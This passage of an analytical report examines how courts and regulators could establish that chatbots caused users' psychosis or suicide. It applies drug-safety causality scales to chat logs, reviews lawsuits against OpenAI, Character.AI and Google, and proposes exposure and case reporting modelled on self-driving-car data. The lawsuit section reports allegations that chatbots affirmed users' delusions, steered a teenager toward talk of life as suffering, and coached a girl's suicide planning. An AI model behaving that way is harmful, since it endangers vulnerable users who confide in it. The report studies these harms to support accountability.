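People who use the fraction as a practical threshold partly accept this objection. Tortini calls such objections "potentially true" but insists that the burden of proof stays with the claimant, who would need evidence that the exposure brought cases forward. In *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), Tortini adds that researchers can calculate ratios for shorter periods after the exposure begins. In the example, if 60 people fell ill in the first year instead of 20, the ratio for that year would be 3 and the fraction 67 per cent. Using a shorter period captures many of the accelerated cases,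 but it still misses people who would have fallen ill later in the same year without the exposure.

Another objection is that the fraction is an average. Tortini's *Contra Parascandola's Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk* discusses a critic who considers the formula invalid in many situations, partly because people differ in susceptibility. Suppose half of the 100 background cases and all 50 additional cases occur in people with a history of psychosis. The fraction is then 50 per cent for them and zero for everyone else. Tortini's answer is to study the relevant subgroup, but for a rare harm that requires far more cases than chatbot researchers have.

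Richard Doll, who helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, thought that we can say only how much an exposure raised an individual's risk. Tortini's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)* responds with an urn model. If 200 of the 300 balls in an urn represent additional cases, a ball picked at random has a two-thirds chance of being one of them. That is a reasonable estimate for someone who knows only that the case involved a user. A court usually knows much more, and in a chatbot case it may have the whole conversation.

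### Applying drug-safety checklists to chat logs

Drug reviewers use checklists to judge whether a drug caused the harm in a single case. The system used by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), which maintains a global database of side-effect reports, sorts cases into "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", and has two more labels for cases that lack information. "Possible" means that the timing fits but a disease or another drug could also explain the harm. For "probable", other explanations must be unlikely and the patient must have improved after stopping the drug. "Certain" requires stronger evidence on all these points, a recognisable drug effect and, if necessary, a recurrence when the patient takes the drug again.

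The Naranjo scale, which dates from 1981, gives points for the answers to ten questions. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful". Investigators can look for the main kinds of evidence in a chat log:

| Criterion | What a log can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Whether delusional messages began before or after heavy use | The illness may have started long before the user wrote about it |
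| Dose | Whether symptoms grew worse as hours of use rose | Early illness can itself increase use |
| Stopping | When use stopped, and whether the beliefs had faded if the user came back | Treatment often starts on the same day |
| Restarting | Whether the beliefs returned after conversations resumed | A relapse can send the user back to the chatbot |
| Alternative causes | Mentions of earlier illness, drugs or bereavement | Users don't tell a chatbot everything |

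In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She recovered in hospital, where she was given antipsychotic medication, then relapsed three months later after more long conversations with chatbots. Before the relapse she had also stopped taking the antipsychotic and gone back to prescription stimulants. These changes in medication could explain her recovery and relapse, as could stopping and restarting chatbot use.

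Her case gets 2 points on the Naranjo scale for timing, 1 for recovery after stopping, 2 for relapse after restarting and −1 for other possible causes. The total of 4 means "possible". If the medication explains both the recovery and the relapse, the total drops to 1, which is still "possible".

A death can score at most 8 on this scale, which is too low for "definite", because nobody can observe what happens after stopping or restarting, and its questions about placebos and blood levels don't apply to chatbots. The question about alternative causes therefore has a large effect, adding 2 points if there are none and subtracting 1 if there are. A death with 2 points for timing and 1 for objective confirmation scores 5 ("probable") if the person had been well, and 2 ("possible") if the person had already been suicidal. Under a strict reading of the WHO-UMC system, both deaths would be "possible"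 at most, because any higher rating requires evidence of improvement after stopping.

Chat logs contain evidence that drug cases lack. A log records the time and wording of every reply, whereas a patient's file doesn't record what a drug did in the body from minute to minute. If a man believes that his neighbours are spying on him, investigators can check whether he or the chatbot first suggested this. They can also send his messages to the same model again, if it is still available, to see how often it gives the same reply.

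No log can show what he would have done without the chatbot, or after a better reply. Logs also omit deleted conversations, other apps and most of a person's life, and they can be so long that either side can find passages to support its story. Reviewers who know that somebody died will see warning signs in remarks they would otherwise ignore. Mixing in logs from similar users who came to no harm, without telling reviewers which are which, would reduce this problem.

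Outsiders may need a court order to see the logs. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give a man's logs to the lawyers of a woman who feared he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

### Market-share liability

Courts have sometimes used market shares when a claimant couldn't prove who had caused an injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. Around 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell couldn't find out which had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each had to pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills. A company with 30 per cent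 of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award.

Over many such cases, each company pays for about as much harm as its own pills caused. This works because the companies used the same formula, so their pills were equally dangerous.

Chatbot cases usually have the opposite problem. The account and the log show which product was used, but the parties dispute whether it caused the harm, and market shares can't settle that. Dividing damages by share of use would also assume that all chatbots are equally dangerous. In the first section's example, product A had 80 per cent of all use but caused 80 additional cases, while product B caused 120. Under market-share liability, A would pay 80 per cent of the damages, although it caused only 40 per cent of the additional cases.

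Proportional liability would fit the dispute better. At a rate ratio of 1.5, each of the 150 claimants would receive a third of their damages, so the company would pay the equivalent of 50 full awards for its 50 excess cases. American courts mostly keep to the all-or-nothing rule.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in February. Coordination works well for general causation, because the plaintiffs can share evidence about what ChatGPT does to people, but each will still have to prove individual causation. In their petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users" and blamed design features such as persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels.

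Different claims rely on different criteria from the drug checklists. The parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin rely partly on timing. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. The family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib point to the absence of other causes. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. They also allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into conversations about life as suffering, which it should be possible to check in the log.

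A Californian man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He has to separate ChatGPT's effect from the normal course of his illness, though he doesn't have to prove that it made him ill.

OpenAI disputed that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death when it answered his parents' lawsuit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued Raine had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. TechSpot reported that OpenAI also accused the family of quoting his logs selectively and said he had broken its terms of use.

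Earlier suicidal thoughts are an alternative cause, but they don't rule out that ChatGPT contributed. Under California law, the test is whether a product was a substantial factor in the harm, and it need not be the only one. The 100 referrals are a count without a denominator. They would be reassuring if ChatGPT had 110 occasions to refer him to help, but much less so if it had 1,000. The terms of use are relevant to who is responsible for his death, not to what caused it.

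In some suits, OpenAI mainly argues that it was not responsible for the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University was planning and had no duty to warn. Developers also argue that nobody can trace a reply to a specific design choice, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). That argument matters in design-defect claims because plaintiffs must show that the defect caused the harm. For some features, such as memory, experts could test the argument by rerunning the conversation many times with and without the feature.

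One set of conversations can also raise separate causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly supported his delusions about her. According to the Daily Journal (2026), a state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to her death and a federal case on whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case because the state case might not resolve it. He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

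The best-known suit against Character.AI, over the death of Sewell Setzer, also named Google as a defendant. In May 2025 the judge denied almost all of the defendants' motions to dismiss, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement from the plaintiff's side. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the product caused his death. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any jury had considered the evidence.

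A North Carolina couple are suing Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, drew their "once-healthy" 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). If her school chose the product, any vulnerability she already had can't explain why she had Gemini rather than another chatbot, though it could explain how much she used it.

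No court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused a particular user's death. In August 2026 the judge in the coordinated cases was still approving the lawyers who would lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 may not need to prove that the product caused any one person's harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, and a state can often win a case about misleading claims without such proof.

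## Rules and data that would supply both cases and exposure

A court can order a chatbot company to produce one user's log, but no law requires these companies to publish both cases and exposure for all their users. The rules for self-driving cars come closer to requiring both.

### Crashes per million miles

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while a vehicle's automation is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require the companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so it supplies cases but no exposure data.

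California collects some data on both collisions and mileage. Companies that test self-driving cars there report their collisions and their test miles, which came to more than 9 million in the year to November 2025. That total excludes driving under commercial permits (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). A second state regulator collects mileage for passenger services. Companies redact much of those reports, but monthly totals of trips and miles remain public (Abdelhalim, *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles*, 2026). In April 2026 the state adopted rules that expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled, with some provisions taking effect later (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

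With both numbers, anyone can calculate a company's rate. Consumer Watchdog reports that safety drivers in Nuro's test cars took over from the software 244 times in 157,561 miles in 2025, or once every 646 miles. In 2024 the rate was once every 2,044 miles. The state warns that these figures are not meant for comparing companies. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will look worse than one that tells them to wait.

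Crashes are a better outcome to count, but the data need a lot of cleaning. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by an insurers' research institute of crashes reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates, crashes with the automation off and events that weren't crashes, which left 736. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 per cent of these to the police. Of the crashes in that 22 per cent, 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved Cruise, 10 involved Zoox and 10 involved other companies.

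In 64 of Waymo's 89 crashes the car had no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that time, so the rate is

> 64 / 50 = 1.3 crashes per million miles

That is 68 per cent below the rate for human drivers in the same places, which works out at about 4. Allowing only for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction could be from about 59 to 75 per cent. The study gives no rate for Cruise or Zoox, because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. According to congress.wiki, a bill introduced in the US Senate in January 2026 would close this gap by requiring reports of monthly miles by model, software version, road type, location and occupancy.

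Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271 million driverless miles by June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Three disputes remain, one of which is about which roads to compare. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. This is fairer than using a city-wide average, but it makes the result depend on a model of how risk varies between streets.

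Reported collisions also differ in severity. In 41 per cent of those Waymo had to report, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Counting only serious injuries avoids trivial collisions but leaves few cases. Waymo's figures imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is compatible with a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. Fatal crashes are rarer still. Americans have slightly more than one per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected even in 271 million miles.

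The human benchmark is uncertain because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo allows for this by raising its injury benchmark from about 2.6 to 3.77, which increases the calculated reduction from 74 to 82 per cent. None of these disputes comes close to reversing the overall result, and outsiders can check this because they have both cases and miles.

### What the law requires of chatbot companies

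The main rules that might supply similar data for chatbots are these:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who sees the data | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Applies to the largest models since August 2025 | EU AI Office or national authorities | Some cases |
| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring | As above | Mainly the company | Possibly both, but not in public |
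| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State emergency office | Neither, for harm to single users |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 | State suicide-prevention office, then the public | Neither, only a count of crisis referrals |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from 2027 | State authorities | Neither, for harm to single users |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force for designated services | Approved researchers | Possibly both |

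The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to report cases. Mengesha and colleagues explain that makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, while "high-risk" systems fall under national authorities. Nobody has to combine or publish these reports. General-purpose chatbots are mostly not high-risk systems under the Act, and a companion app that runs on another company's model may fall outside both groups.

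The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or another listed harm, so a company has to judge whether its chatbot contributed. A company that tells a court its chatbot did not cause a death could easily conclude that it does not have to report it.

The Act requires companies to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the code of practice for general-purpose models specifies a method of analysis. Two companies could therefore comply fully and produce figures that aren't comparable.

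California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to only a handful of developers, and they cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, with 35 people killed or wounded, would fall below it.

SB 243 is much closer to the subject because it covers companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That count measures neither harm nor use. It can rise because more users are in distress or because the chatbot has become better at detecting distress.

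The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This includes a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the chatbot, or a service that contains it, as very large. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. If researchers can use this route, it is the most promising of the six, because they could request conversations and user numbers together. But they would have to apply to each company separately and show that their project concerns a systemic risk in the EU.

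### Proposals for reporting and sharing

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which British doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Psychiatrists would routinely ask new patients about chatbots, as they already ask about drugs. They would record which products a patient used, for how long and at what times of night, and whether stopping had helped. Structured reports would then go to a regulator.

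This would produce much better case reports than news articles do. Asking every patient would also make the reporting probability, q, more similar for famous and obscure products, but q would still be unknown, and perhaps as low as the 2 or 3 per cent for Pandemrix. The scheme would supply no exposure data. Au Yeung and colleagues note the lack of data on people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm.

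Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on adverse events with researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. The data would include borderline events, such as worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm, which could serve as the comparison group that the donated logs lacked. But if each company decides what is borderline, the repositories will reflect the companies' thresholds as much as their users.

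Both proposals need a common set of exposure figures, and the Senate's self-driving bill is a good model for one. For chatbots, the bill's software version would become model version, location would become country, and road type and occupancy would become the user's age band and intensity of use. Chatbot companies already hold most of this data, although they often have to estimate a user's age.

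### A minimum dataset

To compare two companies, an outsider needs two files with matching fields:

| Field | Exposure file | Case file |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Month of use | Month the harm began, and month of the record |
| Place | Country | Country |
| Age | Under 18, 18–25, 26–64, 65 and over | The same bands |
| Version | Model that wrote most of the replies | The same, for the month the harm began |
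| Intensity | Hours of use in the previous month, in bands | The same bands |
| Amount | Users who sent a message that month, with total messages and hours | One row per case, with the type of harm |
| Other products | – | Other chatbots the person used |

The companies supply the exposure file. The cases should come from hospitals and coroners, who record a first psychotic episode or a suicide whether or not anyone suspects a chatbot. An independent body, such as a national statistics office, then asks every company which of these people used its product in the month of the episode or death. A person counts as a product's case only if they also count in its exposure figures.

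Suppose that this produces the following figures on first psychotic episodes in one country over a year. The last column shows how many of the cases also reached a voluntary reporting scheme:

| | User-years | Cases | Cases per 100,000 | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, adults | 9 million | 1,800 | 20 | |
| A, under 18 | 1 million | 300 | 30 | |
| A, everyone | 10 million | 2,100 | 21 | 42 |
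| B, adults | 600,000 | 150 | 25 | |
| B, under 18 | 400,000 | 180 | 45 | |
| B, everyone | 1 million | 330 | 33 | 4 |

The analysis then has four steps:

1. Add up the monthly users and divide by 12 to get user-years. Divide the cases by these. B's overall rate is 1.6 times A's.
2. Standardise both rates by age, say to a population with 10 per cent under 18. A's rate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21, and B's is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 45 = 27. The ratio falls to 1.3, with an interval of 1.1 to 1.5.
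3. Divide the voluntary reports by the cases to estimate q. It is 2 per cent for A and 1.2 per cent for B. Anyone who had only the voluntary reports would have found about four per million user-years for both products and concluded that they were equally safe.
4. Repeat the comparison for each model version and each band of intensity. If B's excess appears only among people who used one version, that version needs a closer look. If it disappears among equally heavy users, the result is ambiguous, because B's design may have made them heavy users.

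The ratio of 1.3 is still a comparison of rates, not an estimate of what B caused. Hospitals know which patients had earlier diagnoses, but companies don't know how many of their users had them, so researchers can't use the two files to adjust for previous illness. The files would show whether there is a difference to explain, and researchers could then use a cohort study or a staggered update to investigate the cause.

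### Objections

The exposure file raises few privacy problems, because it contains only totals and the companies can merge any cell with very few users. Linking patients to accounts is far more sensitive. OpenAI could learn that a user had been in hospital, and a hospital could learn what a patient used a chatbot for. The best safeguard is for the independent body to match records using coded identifiers, keep the case file in a secure facility and publish only rates. NHTSA takes similar but smaller precautions, withholding the last six digits of a vehicle's identification number and the day of a crash. Even with these safeguards, people who know that such matching exists may confide less in a chatbot. Asking for consent would bring back the selection bias that the design is meant to avoid.

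Companies may also object that monthly figures by model version would help their competitors. But they already announce their user totals when the numbers are favorable, which weakens the case for secrecy. NHTSA lets carmakers request confidentiality for the software version and the description of a crash. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Publishing chatbot figures six months late would remove most of their commercial value but little of their scientific value. Companies should have to include the model version, because without it nobody can tell whether an update helped.

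Companies can lower their reported harm rates by defining "user" broadly. If a company has 10 million people who chat and another 10 million who only see AI summaries in its search engine, counting both groups as users halves its rate. The rules should define a user as someone who sent a message, and auditors should check the totals against the company's logs. Requiring companies to report messages and hours as well makes inflated user counts easier to spot, since the additional "users" would have sent almost nothing.

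Even a change of definition made in good faith can make later counts not comparable with earlier ones. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025. A fall in reports after that date therefore doesn't show that the cars became safer. Regulators who change a definition should have companies report under both versions for a year.

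The most serious objection to reporting rules is that they punish the companies that look hardest for harm. NHTSA warns that a carmaker with good remote monitoring may report more crashes than one without it simply because it learns of more. According to Consumer Reports, Ford monitored its cars for internal purposes but had not set up the system to send crash data. It learned of one fatal crash from social media two weeks later and of another from federal investigators after a month. SB 243 could have the same effect on chatbots. If two companies' products each have 1,000 users in crisis, and one company detects 800 of them while the other detects 200, the first will report four times as many referrals.

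Consumer Reports suggests that a company with the technical ability to detect incidents should have a duty to find and report them. That would help, but companies could still differ in how well they search. For deaths and hospital admissions, taking the cases from hospitals and coroners solves this problem, because the count no longer depends on the company's effort. Undesired responses appear only in the logs, so an outside auditor would have to apply the same classifier to every company's logs.
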